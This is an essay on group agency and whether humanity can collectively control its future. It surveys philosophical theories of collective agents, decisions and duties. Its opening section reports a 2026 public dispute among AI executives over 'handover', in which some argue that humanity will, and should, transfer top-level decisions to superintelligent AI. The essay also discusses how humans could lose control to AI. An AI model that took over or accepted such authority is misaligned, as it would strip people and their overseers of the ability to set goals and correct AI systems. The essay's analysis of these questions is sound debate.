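# Group agency and whether humanity can collectively hold control of its future

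## Who is meant when people say that humanity stays in control

Group agency is the capacity of a group, as distinct from its members, to form beliefs and goals and act on them. Many philosophers ascribe it to companies and states, and they disagree about how much further it extends. Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) makes this question pressing for humanity as a whole. People who build or study AI say that humanity should stay in control of its future, or warn that it will lose that control to machines. Both statements treat humanity as something that can hold control, as a person can. Whether eight billion people can do so depends on how groups make decisions and what it means for a group to have control.

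### The dispute over handover in November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies quarrelled in public over handover, a deliberate transfer of the highest-level decisions from humans to AI. They had in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. Proponents argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, perhaps unethical. They point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human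 drivers.

Mills linked this outlook to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in a February interview that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had also described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. But according to the same report, Amodei had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than a machine would, and a spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

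Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote in a post that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared the matter to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority might decide more efficiently, that would be no reason to give up self-determination. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but said his view was "mixed" on letting AI do jobs such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The post did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*), and Axios stood by its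 report.

Amodei's rivals had already taken positions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI, and called for technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported that Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, at a conference that month, rejected a gradual handover as a terrible idea. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei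 accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as before.

None of the three executives wants AI to govern. The Anthropic employees in Mills's report seem to hold a different view, and people elsewhere may share it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. Ball explained that people in the industry think this outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

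Nobody in the dispute settled who the humans are. Amodei comes closest, since the democratic processes he appeals to already exist, but they exist inside states. No election has ever had all of humanity as its electorate, and the US Congress can pass a law that binds a company in California without anyone in Lagos or Jakarta having had a vote. Wang moves between "humanity", which would have to keep control, and "all humans", each of whom would gain agency. OpenAI asks in a single sentence for individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future, as though these went together.

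Individuals' control over their own lives and humanity's control over its future can exist without each other. Suppose everyone acquires a very able AI assistant and uses it to outbid and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Each person can then do more than before, but the overall result may be one that nobody chose or wanted. A world government, on the other hand, might steer humanity quite firmly while most people had little say over their own lives.

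Advocates of handover face the same problem. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), which is critical of the whole idea, Ruxandra Teslo reports on conversations with AI developers in San Francisco and finds it hard to see where the consent of most of humanity would come in. A transfer requires someone who holds control and can give it away. If the board of one company asked a superintelligence to arrange the world as it saw fit, the decision would be the board's, even if people described it as humanity's.

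### Four readings of "we"

In *We Now Control Our Evolution*, the philosopher Miller (2014) examined a similar ambiguity in the claim, then increasingly common among scientists and philosophers, that technology had made humanity able to direct its own evolution. The word "we" is vague, and Miller found four things it might mean: the bundle of all living humans, a leader who guides the combined species, each individual acting separately, or a mixture of these in which the future course of evolution resembles the outcome of a market. Each reading runs into difficulties. Miller concluded that people should understand their role as something other than controllers of their evolution, although how they handle their fate through technology remains all-important.

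The readings apply easily to AI, and so do their difficulties. A bundle of people has no will of its own. If half of all living humans favoured a ban on superintelligence and half opposed it, the bundle would favour neither side, and even a large majority's opinion would not be a decision until some rule made it one. A leader supplies the missing will, but then the leader controls the future, including the rest of humanity. Amodei, Altman and Wang would presumably all reject that arrangement, though a company whose executives alone decide what a superintelligence may do would come uncomfortably close to it.

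If "we" means each person separately, Wang's hope for greater individual agency makes sense, but that agency is limited. Someone may control their career and household and still have no influence on whether a laboratory trains its next model. The market reading probably best describes how AI is being developed now, since companies respond to customers, investors and one another, and OpenAI itself counts competition as a source of choice and a check on concentrated power. Companies in a market respond to what people want, in proportion to what those people can pay. But no participant sets the total outcome as a goal, and no one is responsible for changing course if it turns out badly.

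The philosopher Toby Ord is more willing to speak of humanity as an agent. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, written in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, he conceded that "humanity is not a coherent agent": people disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he argued that the same is true of every collective agent, and people still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. Humanity can therefore be thought of as if it were a single person, whom Ord compares to an adolescent growing in strength faster than in prudence, in order to ask what people could accomplish together and what responsibilities they share.

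The comparison works for that purpose, but it gives less support to the idea that humanity can hold control. A company's staff quarrel too, but its board can settle the matter with a vote, and the company then acts on the result. Humanity has no board to do this. Having interests does not require an ability to decide, since a newborn child has interests but controls almost nothing. Ord's humanity also includes the hundred billion people who have died and the generations not yet born, who may well have claims on the living but cannot take part in any decision. One can accept everything Ord says about what would be good for humanity and still doubt that humanity can pursue it.

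### What it takes to be in control

Much writing about loss of control to AI never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and the winner of a fair lottery did not control the draw, because they could not reliably win it.

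This definition concerns what the holder of control wants and gets, and power over other things matters only as a means to that. So AI systems could cause people to lose control of their food supply by disrupting it, without gaining control of anything themselves. People could also keep control of what they care about without directly commanding every machine.

Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control. One of their examples, a delivery company with trucks and drivers, can illustrate all four.

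The company must be able to set and change its goals. It aims to deliver parcels on time and at a reasonable cost. When bad weather closes a road, it may send the parcels another way, deliver them late, or cancel the delivery if every alternative costs too much. A company that could only keep sending trucks down the closed road would have lost control even though it still had a goal.

It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Someone has to learn where the trucks are and which roads are open, choose a response, and get instructions to the drivers. These steps then have to be repeated, because each intervention changes the situation. A dispatcher with excellent maps but no way to reach the drivers has only part of the loop.

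The third requirement is enough capacity to handle the disturbances the company meets. Chin and colleagues, following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, call this requisite variety. Ten trucks may be enough on a quiet day in March but too few in the week before Christmas. Speed matters too. A company that checks the roads once a day cannot respond in time to a storm that closes them within the hour. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, so spare trucks that company policy never allows onto the road add nothing to the company's control.

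Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. The drivers are people with aims of their own, so the company uses schedules, rules and bonuses to make timely delivery worth their while. Only the aims that bear on the work need to fit, so it doesn't matter if a driver spends weekends learning the guitar. However, enforcing alignment through tighter rules often leaves the company less able to respond to problems. A driver who may never leave the prescribed route, for example, cannot get around an accident.

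Chin and colleagues also express the idea as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system, meaning the people and resources that the holder uses to pursue that goal. Then *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. A holder is in control of *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for some system *s* available to it. A holder can therefore control one goal and not another, even when one is part of the other. The delivery company controls whether parcels arrive but leaves each turn of the wheel to the driver. A complete claim about control must therefore specify who is in control and at what level.

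This distinction explains why, in the November dispute, Amodei could favour automating some tasks and oppose government by AI without contradicting himself. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up the steering but still chooses the destination. The distinction is harder to maintain in the economy he sketched in 2024, because deciding whom to reward comes close to setting a society's goals. It can also blur unintentionally. A minister who only ever picks from options drafted by an AI still signs the decisions, but the AI has done much of the goal-setting.

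Chin and colleagues count many kinds of groups as possible holders of control, including companies, the field of mathematics, and even humanity as a whole. No one formally adopted the field's goal of discovering mathematical truths, so observers infer it from what mathematicians do. Such inferences become riskier as groups get larger and looser. For example, people have reliably warmed the planet by burning coal and oil for generations, but nobody concludes that warming was humanity's goal.

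### One effect, one action, one agent

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes three levels at which people combine. At the lowest level, many separate actions have one effect. Walkers who each take a short cut across a lawn wear a path into it without intending to. The world's carbon emitters are in the same position. They are a non-agentive group, meaning a group of agents that is not itself an agent.

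At the next level, many people perform one action together. Neighbours who push a car out of the snow each intend to do their part in a common effort and rely on the others to do theirs. Philosophers call this interlocking set of intentions a shared intention. Once the car is free, the neighbours go home, and no group remains that has beliefs or plans of its own.

At the highest level, many people make up a single agent. A company, for example, forms its own views and goals, acts on them fairly consistently, and can continue to do so after all its founders have left.

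The levels differ sharply on the four requirements. The walkers have no control over the path, because making it was never anyone's goal. The neighbours have some control for about ten minutes, because they have a goal, can see whether the car moves, and can push harder. If it stays stuck, though, they have to agree again on what to do, and some may leave. The company has a standing way to revise its goals. Control of the future would require revising goals repeatedly over decades, in circumstances no one can foresee, which is a reason to suspect that only an agent could hold it.

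The argument is not conclusive. A long series of joint actions, each taking up where the last had failed, might achieve the same result. Ord mentions the eradication of smallpox as a project too great for any individual or country, and it succeeded without a world government. But it is a separate question whether humanity eradicated smallpox or certain states and organisations did so to everyone's benefit. People might also steer agents such as governments without together forming an agent. Humanity may so far only have produced effects. The evidence therefore has to show whether it ever acts as one or amounts to one agent, and whether it must be an agent to control its future.

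## What makes a group an agent

Philosophers disagree about what makes a collection of people an agent. Most have had companies, courts or pairs of friends in mind, so it isn't obvious what their criteria imply for the human species. Three cases help show how the criteria differ: a chess club with thirty members and an elected committee, a delivery company, and everyone alive.

### One voice for many people

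Thomas Hobbes gave an early answer in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He took his terms from the stage, where the Latin word *persona* meant an actor's mask. A representative is an "actor" who speaks and acts in the name of others, the "authors", who own whatever the actor does within the authority they have given. A multitude becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents it with the consent of each member. It counts as one person because its representative is one, even though its members remain as varied as before.

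Members therefore don't have to share a goal or a view of the world, as long as each has authorised the same representative. If the representative is an assembly, the majority speaks for it. Hobbes reasoned that opposing votes cancel out and the remaining votes stand uncontradicted. A tie often leaves the assembly without a decision. An assembly in which every member has a veto is hardly a representative at all, and Hobbes thought it unfit to govern, especially in wartime.

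The chess club meets this criterion because people who join it accept that the committee speaks for them. The company meets it through its directors. A group's size is no obstacle in principle, since Hobbes meant the scheme for whole commonwealths. But humanity has no representative whom everyone alive has authorised. Hobbes held that an actor who pretends to have authority binds only himself, so a chief executive or diplomat who speaks "for humanity" does not commit humanity to anything. Children are a further difficulty, because in Hobbes's account they cannot authorise anyone, and a guardian can act for them only where a state already exists.

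Having a representative is not enough to make something an agent. Hobbes allowed an overseer to represent a bridge or a hospital, but a bridge does not acquire goals by having an overseer. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, raises a related worry about groups whose single spokesperson decides what the group wants and believes. Such a group may be an agent, but one could equally well describe it as a powerful individual with many helpers.

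### Goals, beliefs and action that fits them

Much of the current debate responds to *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by Pettit and the philosopher Christian List. They begin with agents in general and then ask whether groups can be agents. An agent has goals, represents its surroundings, and acts on those representations to achieve its goals. It has to do this reliably and in more than one kind of situation.

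Pettit illustrates agency with a simple robot that sets fallen objects upright on a table. It finds a bottle on its side, moves to it and stands it up, and it adjusts if the next bottle is taller or further away. A sunflower reliably turns with the sun, but it copes with too little variation to count as an agent. The robot only has to be reliable under normal conditions, so it still counts as an agent if odd lighting sometimes misleads it or it occasionally knocks a bottle off the table.

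Suppose strangers on a beach see a child in danger of drowning. Nobody can reach the child alone, so they form a human chain and pull the child out. Pettit denies that these rescuers are a group agent, because they had a plan for this rescue but no plan for how to make other plans together. Nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. An observer could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would come up with.

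Pettit counts chess clubs and companies as agents, along with churches, trade unions, political parties and states. If the landlord sells the hall where a chess club meets, the committee will meet, look for another room and perhaps ask the members for higher dues. The principle is the same for a company, though it can cope with a wider range of surprises.

Such a group also needs consistent views. Majority voting cannot guarantee this, because voters who are each consistent can produce an inconsistent set of majority verdicts, a problem called the discursive dilemma. The group therefore needs a way to notice and repair contradictions. List and Pettit write that a group agent has a mind of its own because the repaired position may include a judgment that most members reject.

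Pettit holds that the members of a group agent must knowingly go along with its procedures and accept that others will play their parts. Ants and bees keep a colony going mechanically, but he doubts that humans could form a group agent that way. Members need not want the group to succeed, though. A climber may know that a dangerous climb puts her health at risk, regret this, and go anyway. Similarly, someone who takes a warehouse job because the alternative is hunger can knowingly help sustain the company without caring about its goals. She need not understand how the company works, as long as she assumes that it has fairly reliable procedures and that she contributes to what it does.

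Group agents can also commit themselves. If a man announces that he intends to repay a loan and then doesn't, he can say he misjudged his own mind. A company can't use this excuse, because it forms the intention by officially stating it. If the company also promises to repay, it can't excuse itself by saying it has since changed its mind. Pettit thinks groups probably need this ability to commit themselves to do their usual work, since creditors, customers and workers must be able to rely on them.

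Humanity falls well short of all this. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in ten years, one could try to predict how the American and Chinese governments would respond and whether they would cooperate. But that would be like predicting what the people on the beach would have done on the cliff, because humanity has no organisation of its own that would settle the answer. It lacks a procedure, and billions of people would have to go along with one knowingly. Size alone does not prevent group agency, since India and China each have more than 1.4 billion people and a state that Pettit would count as a group agent. It is also puzzling how humanity could even start to become an agent. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it hard to see how a collection of people could take the step that makes it an agent unless it already is one.

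### Decision structures and points of view

In the 1970s, Peter French defended the agency of companies by appealing to what he called their internal decision structure, which Pettit treats as broadly the same thing as the organisational structure in his and List's theory. French's structure includes a chart of positions and levels of authority, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. A regional manager may want to close a depot, but the company itself intends to close it only once the proposal has gone through the right offices and fits company policy. The people who approved the closure may each have had private motives, but the intention is still the company's as long as they acted in their roles.

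French contrasted organisations of this kind with aggregates, such as crowds. An organisation has decision procedures, roles that give some members power over others, and enforced standards of conduct that are stricter than those that apply outside it. The chess club has all three, though less fully than the company. An organisation can also grow by adding levels, so it can include many strangers without much difficulty. Humanity as a whole is an aggregate, and the requirement of stricter standards does not make sense for it, since no people are outside it.

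A chart can misdescribe how a company makes decisions, for instance if the directors approve whatever the founder's daughter suggests. A company could also have the whole of French's decision structure without any people. The philosopher Patricia Werhane imagined one, called Robotron, run entirely by robots and computers. If a decision structure is enough for agency, a company could remain an agent after its last human had left, and a decision structure for the world would not by itself keep people in charge of the world.

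Carol Rovane sets a more demanding standard. She holds that an agent exists where thoughts and actions proceed from a single point of view, with a commitment to making them rational as a whole. This commitment requires bringing together all the relevant considerations and resolving conflicts among them before acting. Such a point of view has no naturally fixed size, so it may coincide with one human life or include parts of many. When an accountant works out how her company should deal with a late payment, her reasoning can belong to the company's point of view, while her thoughts about her marriage belong to a smaller one. Rovane concludes that people who form a group agent typically become somewhat fragmented as individuals, whereas List and Pettit hold that they remain the same natural persons.

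Voting is a poor way to achieve this kind of unity. Suppose two members of the chess club both vote to leave the local league, one because the travel is expensive and the other because the club keeps losing. They agree on this question, but their different reasons will probably divide them on the next one. A club that decides everything by vote is unlikely to reason consistently from one decision to the next. It would do better if its members shared their reasons and worked out together what followed from them.

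Rovane uses this model as a standard, so the further a group is from it in practice, the weaker the case for calling the group an agent. She does not present it as realistic for most political decisions or for any very large group, and everyone alive, taken as a group, is about as far from it as possible. Billions of people might still reason separately and reach the same conclusion, for example that human extinction would be terrible. Rousseau and Rawls imagined citizens settling the basic principles of a state in roughly this way. Rovane regards such agreement as a limiting case of group agency at best, and it does not help people answer more specific questions, such as which AI systems a company may build.

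### Commitments and intentions that people share

Margaret Gilbert's theory starts from smaller undertakings, such as two people going for a walk. Each openly expresses readiness to be jointly committed with the other, and the joint commitment then binds them both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Gilbert holds that they also need everyone's agreement to drop the plan, change it significantly or release anybody from it. Some philosophers find this too strict, because nobody may withdraw alone. The chess club can soften the rule if its members agree in advance that anyone may resign. A company's founders may be jointly committed in Gilbert's sense, but many of its employees have only signed a contract.

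Gilbert has argued that strangers can be jointly committed without knowing one another individually. Each person would still have to express readiness to commit in a way the others could know about, and eight billion people have never done that about anything. If they did, the commitment might weaken their control, because under Gilbert's rule any one person could stop the others from revising their goals.

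John Searle and Michael Bratman explain how people can act together without any new agent coming into existence. In Searle's example, people in a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. In another case, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance performance. They act together only when they are dancing. Searle thinks that each dancer has a "we-intention", an intention about what they are doing together, and that the dancer's intention to run to the shelter depends on it. He locates we-intentions in individual minds but denies that they consist of ordinary individual intentions. A person can have a we-intention by mistake, for example by thinking "we are pushing the car" when the other person is only leaning against it to stretch.

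In another of Searle's examples, business graduates who know Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand each intend to do their part to help humanity by pursuing selfish interests. They do not act together, because cooperation plays no role in what they intend. The same is true of AI companies that compete in the sincere belief that competition serves humanity.

Bratman, unlike Searle, builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions. Two people who want to paint a house together must each intend that they paint it and that their more detailed plans mesh. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple, they don't yet share an intention. They must also be willing to adjust if their plans conflict later. They may have different reasons for taking part, just as legislators from rival parties can pass a law together while finding each other's motives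 unacceptable.

Two members of the chess club who organise a tournament can easily meet these conditions. Many teams within the company will meet them too, but the company as a whole probably won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physics student whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student contributes to that goal but cares only about a career, a family and a mortgage. Many employees similarly help their company pursue its goals without sharing an intention with its directors.

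*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a paper on Bratman's theory, describes its subject as small-scale activity such as having a conversation or building a boat. At that scale, Bratman can explain what people do together without appealing to a group-level agent. Eight billion people could not realistically meet the theory's conditions, since each would have to intend that everyone act together and be ready to fit their own plans to everyone else's.

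Conventions can help strangers coordinate. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. From about two million years ago, early humans hunted in small groups whose members all knew one another. About 150,000 years ago, people began to coordinate within large cultural groups without making personal arrangements first, because they relied on norms that everyone had learned and knew the others had learned. But these norms belonged to particular groups, which competed with others for resources. Tomasello's account therefore explains how strangers can cooperate, but gives little reason to expect that they will do so as one species.

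### Whether group agents are real

Spiegel uses this evolutionary account to argue that group agents do not exist. In Spiegel's view, people who call Russia an aggressor are using shorthand for many individuals who have synchronised their intentions and are waging a war. The shorthand is harmless unless someone takes it literally and looks for an agent beyond those individuals.

List and Pettit take talk of group agents literally. They argue that it often explains what groups do more simply, and that someone who looks only at individuals will miss patterns in the groups' behaviour. Spiegel replies that the laws of thermodynamics describe a gas much more simply than a list of its particles could, yet follow entirely from the statistical behaviour of those particles, so a convenient description does not show that anything further exists. Spiegel also suggests that AI may help to describe collective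 behaviour in ever more individual detail.

Spiegel has shown that usefulness alone cannot establish that group agents are real. But group agents could still be real even if they can be reduced to individuals. Physicists who explain temperature by the motion of molecules do not usually conclude that nothing has a temperature.

List and Pettit also appeal to the independence of a group's judgments. They reject any mysterious collective force, such as the one they find in Rousseau's general will, and hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, meaning that the attitudes cannot differ unless the contributions do. However, an observer often cannot infer the group's view on a question from the members' views on it. Spiegel objects that List and Pettit simply stipulate an agent where voting fails to produce a consistent result. One might just as well conclude that no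 group view has formed, or look for a better voting rule.

Pettit argues that when majority votes conflict, members who want to act as a group have to choose which judgment to give up. If they cannot agree, the group fails and may have to dissolve. If they agree, they create a view that the group did not hold before and then act on it. Pettit adds that the members remain ultimately in charge, however independent the group's view may be.

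The two sides also disagree about an analogy with the brain. List and Pettit note that psychologists explain what a person does by citing beliefs and desires, because nobody could predict it from the behaviour of neurons. They think the difficulty of predicting a group from its members justifies talk of group agents in the same way. Spiegel answers that people have other grounds for believing in individual minds, but not in group minds. Predictions about a group may also depend on its members more than the analogy suggests. If members vote strategically, an observer has to study their motives to predict what the group will do next.

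Responsibility is perhaps the hardest issue for sceptics of group agency. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm collected data on about 87 million Facebook users without their consent, an American regulator fined Facebook around five billion dollars. List and Pettit argue that people must be able to hold a group responsible in such cases, because otherwise they could not condemn a badly designed organisation when no individual culprit can be found. Spiegel asks who suffers from the fine, since it may be an employee who knew nothing and loses a job, or an equally ignorant investor. This is a good reason to be careful about punishing companies, but a weaker objection to the idea that Facebook had rules and procedures of its own, which the fine could push it to change.

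One can reject List and Pettit's theory without accepting Spiegel's conclusion. Urfalino (2017), in *The Reality of Group Agency*, criticises the theory but proposes a different conception of collective entities. One can also accept that group agents exist but doubt that a whole company is one. If a few managers make every decision and thousands of workers follow instructions, perhaps only the managers form an agent. The same doubt would apply to a world government with eight billion subjects.

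The dispute over whether group agents are real matters less for control than one might expect. Even if Spiegel is right that a delivery company's control over its parcels is really control by many synchronised individuals, those individuals still need a way to set goals together, find out what is happening and change course. Unlike the company's staff, the world's carbon emitters have no way to do this, whichever theory of groups is correct.

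### The three cases compared

| Criterion | What it requires | Chess club | Company | Everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A representative whom every member has authorised | Yes | Yes | No |
| List and Pettit | Goals, beliefs and procedures that guide consistent action in varied situations | Yes, within a narrow range | Yes | No |
| French | Defined roles and rules that identify the group's decisions | Yes, in a simple form | Yes | No |
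| Rovane | Reasoning from a single point of view | Occasionally | In part | No |
| Gilbert | An openly expressed joint commitment | Yes | Among some members | No |
| Searle and Bratman | Intentions to act together, without a new agent | Yes, in joint projects | Within teams | No |

The people alive today, taken together, meet none of these criteria. Even Spiegel, who does not believe in group agents, thinks people must at least share a desire to belong to a group before they can behave as one, and nobody has ever asked all living people whether they want to belong to a group that includes everyone.

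The theories differ more on whether humanity could become an agent than on whether it is one now. Hobbes, List and Pettit, and French set no upper limit on membership, so humanity might qualify if billions of people knowingly accepted a common representative or decision procedure. Gilbert would require nearly universal agreement, both to form the group and to change its course. Rovane and Bratman describe groups whose members think and plan together more closely than eight billion people realistically could.

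## Whether humanity can do things it cannot decide to do

Even people who deny that humanity is an agent say that it can wreck the climate or drive itself to extinction. They may mean this only loosely, as when someone says that a volcano can erupt. But Stephanie Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that groups like humanity really do have abilities, although they are not agents. She also argues that such groups cannot make decisions. If she is right on both points, humanity has abilities, which control requires, but cannot make the decisions that control also requires.

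### Abilities that belong to a group

An ability, in Collins's sense, concerns behaviour that comes from intentions, including habits and deliberate omissions. A pill's power to cure a headache is not an ability, because a pill has no intentions. People also have powers that are not abilities. For example, someone who knows English cannot help understanding a sentence she overhears, though she can choose whether to speak the language.

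Some abilities seem to belong to several people at once. If Hannah plays the piano and Jane plays the flute, they can play a duet, even if they have never met. A mob whose members have different motives can storm the US Capitol. Buyers and sellers can bring the price of milk to a common level, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable. None of these groups is an agent by the standard Collins takes from Rovane, because none is committed to making its attitudes rational as a whole.

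Collins gives three reasons to think that groups, and not only individuals, have abilities. Nobody in the mob can storm the building alone or make sure that the others act at the same time, so the ability depends on how people's actions fit together. A group can also keep an ability when its members' abilities change. For example, humanity could still ruin the planet if one person ran out of money for flights and another gained the means to cut down trees. Finally, the group's ability often explains the result better than a long list of individual abilities would, as with the price of milk.

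Collins argues that a non-agentive group can produce an outcome if and only if each member can behave in ways that form part of a pattern across the group, and that pattern would robustly secure the outcome. "Robustly" means that the pattern would still work if circumstances were somewhat different. Members need not want the outcome or even have thought about it. Anne Schwenkenbecher, by contrast, holds that people have a joint ability only if they could, in principle, combine their contributions intentionally. Collins replies that some outcomes may come about only when people don't intentionally combine their contributions. For example, a market price might depend on everyone thinking of their own interests, much as a person can fall asleep only unintentionally.

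Humanity's ability to make the Earth uninhabitable easily passes this test. People can burn fuel and clear forests, and if enough of them did, the Earth would become uninhabitable no matter which people took part.

A stranger case is humanity's ability to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. This will almost certainly not happen, but Collins thinks that is only because people have no reason to do it. If aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless everyone complied, and broadcast the threat, nobody would doubt that people were able to. She considers this result politically important because it stops people from claiming they can't do something when they are only unwilling.

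Suppose fifty philosophers play darts. Each can throw a dart towards the bull's eye, but the group is not able to hit it with all fifty. In most similar situations at least one of them would miss, so fifty hits would be a fluke.

Whether a group is able to bring about an outcome can depend on how the outcome is described. In early 1989 no group was able to make the Berlin Wall fall on 9 November, because no pattern of behaviour would have reliably produced that date. But some group was probably able to make it fall. Ability also comes in degrees. East Germans were more able to bring down the Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if the actions open to them in 1989 would have succeeded in a wider range of circumstances.

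The outcomes in the nose case and the darts case are both unlikely, but for different reasons. The philosophers might fail even if they all did their part, whereas the nose-touchers would succeed if they did theirs. Only the chance of failing when everyone does their part counts against an ability in Collins's sense. This makes abilities much easier to have than control. For example, a town's van drivers, with no company to organise them, could deliver every parcel tomorrow even if most of them plan to go fishing, but nobody would say that they were in control of the town's deliveries.

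Large groups also have the abilities of the smaller groups within them. Collins imagines two journalists, Anna and Berta, who each know a different scandalous fact and could together bring down a government. If they are grouped with Carol, who knows neither fact, the three can still do it, since Carol only has to stay out of the way. Collins accepts that humanity can therefore bring down the government too, though saying so may be pointless. By the same reasoning, if the staff of one laboratory can build a superintelligence, then humanity can build one, with nearly everybody contributing by not interfering. Someone could therefore know that humanity can do something and still know very little about who has the power to do it.

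### Three things that look like a group decision

Collins considers three ways in which an unorganised group might seem to decide something.

In the simplest case, everyone makes the same decision. Suppose each person decides to halt climate change, perhaps because somebody raises a banner saying that humanity will do so and others join as they see support grow. Collins denies that humanity has decided anything here, for three reasons. The group decision could come about only by everyone agreeing, and "humanity decided" explains no more than "each human decided". Most importantly, each person had the final say over their own decision.

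The first of these reasons is rather weak. A jury that must be unanimous can also convict in only one way, and it clearly makes decisions. But a jury has a rule under which agreement among its members counts as a verdict. Humanity has no such rule for unanimous or majority votes. Collins thinks that a group with a majority rule would already have the commitment that makes it an agent. That doesn't seem to follow, since strangers on a bus can vote on whether to open the windows without committing themselves to anything further. A one-off rule might allow humanity to make a single decision, but it would not cover how to revise that decision later.

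Members of an internet forum might debate until each decides to aim at halting climate change, and some might put heavy pressure on others. Collins holds that these are still individual decisions, even if the people who applied the pressure must answer for it. Someone who promises to do whatever the others in the forum do hasn't handed the decision over to the forum, because she will be following what many individuals have each decided.

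Two people can settle what they will both do by making conditional commitments. In an example from the philosopher David Velleman, one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other answers "Then I will". Neither statement settles anything alone, and Velleman concludes that each person has placed their behaviour under the joint control of both.

Collins compares this to a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does. Two decisions cause the turn, but the driver in front has not taken part in a group decision and may not know about the car behind. Velleman requires the statements to be public and the second to respond to the first, which excludes the unwitting driver. But Collins argues that the exchange is still only a series of events that helps cause each person to walk, and that not every cause of behaviour is a decision.

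This sounds strained for two friends, because most people would say they had decided together to go for a walk. But the example does less to show that humanity could decide something together. If eight billion people each promised to stop burning coal provided that everyone else did, a single refusal would release all the others from their promises. If everyone did promise, they would have settled only that one question, and they could change course only by collecting eight billion promises again.

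Collins's generous account of ability faces a further difficulty, which Björnsson raised against an earlier version of it in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*. Strangers on a beach can quickly organise to save a swimmer if one suggests a plan and the others agree. Since they can produce a group decision this way, it is puzzling to say that they are unable to make one. Speed can't be what distinguishes them from a parliament, because some parliamentary procedures take years, while the strangers may need only a moment. Reliability doesn't obviously distinguish them either, because when everyone can see what is needed, strangers may act more dependably than a parliament struggling to form a government.

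In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins answers that the strangers lack a standing ability to decide and can decide only by first becoming an organised group. She adds that a decision governs what the decider does afterwards and fits in with its other beliefs and intentions. Something can produce an outcome, as the weather does, without meeting either condition.

People could all accept a common procedure in the same sense in which they could all touch their noses on Tuesday, so humanity may be able to become something that decides, but it has no standing ability to decide now. Lacking that ability hardly matters for a single rescue, but people who want to control their future will need to decide repeatedly, often without time to organise from scratch.

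### Whether an unorganised group can have duties

OpenAI's essay title, *People must remain in control of the future*, reads like a demand on everyone. If humanity cannot decide, it is unclear who has to meet that demand. Collins argues that only things that can make decisions can have obligations, because the point of an obligation is to guide decisions. People make demands of adults, companies and states, but not of infants or volcanoes. If God or aliens told humanity through a loudspeaker to halt climate change, each listener would naturally feel that the task was beyond their power. Collins concludes that humanity can probably alleviate global warming but has no duty to do so. The duties that global warming creates belong to individual people and organised groups.

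Many philosophers think this is too restrictive, and their best examples are small emergencies. Blomberg and Petersson (2020) describe two people who can rescue two children only by acting together. It makes sense to tell the pair that they must save the children. In a 1970 paper, Virginia Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car. The second smallest strangles the smallest over several minutes while the other five look on. None of the five could have stopped the attack alone, but two or more together almost certainly could have, without serious injury. Held considered the bystanders collectively responsible, although they had no leader or procedure.

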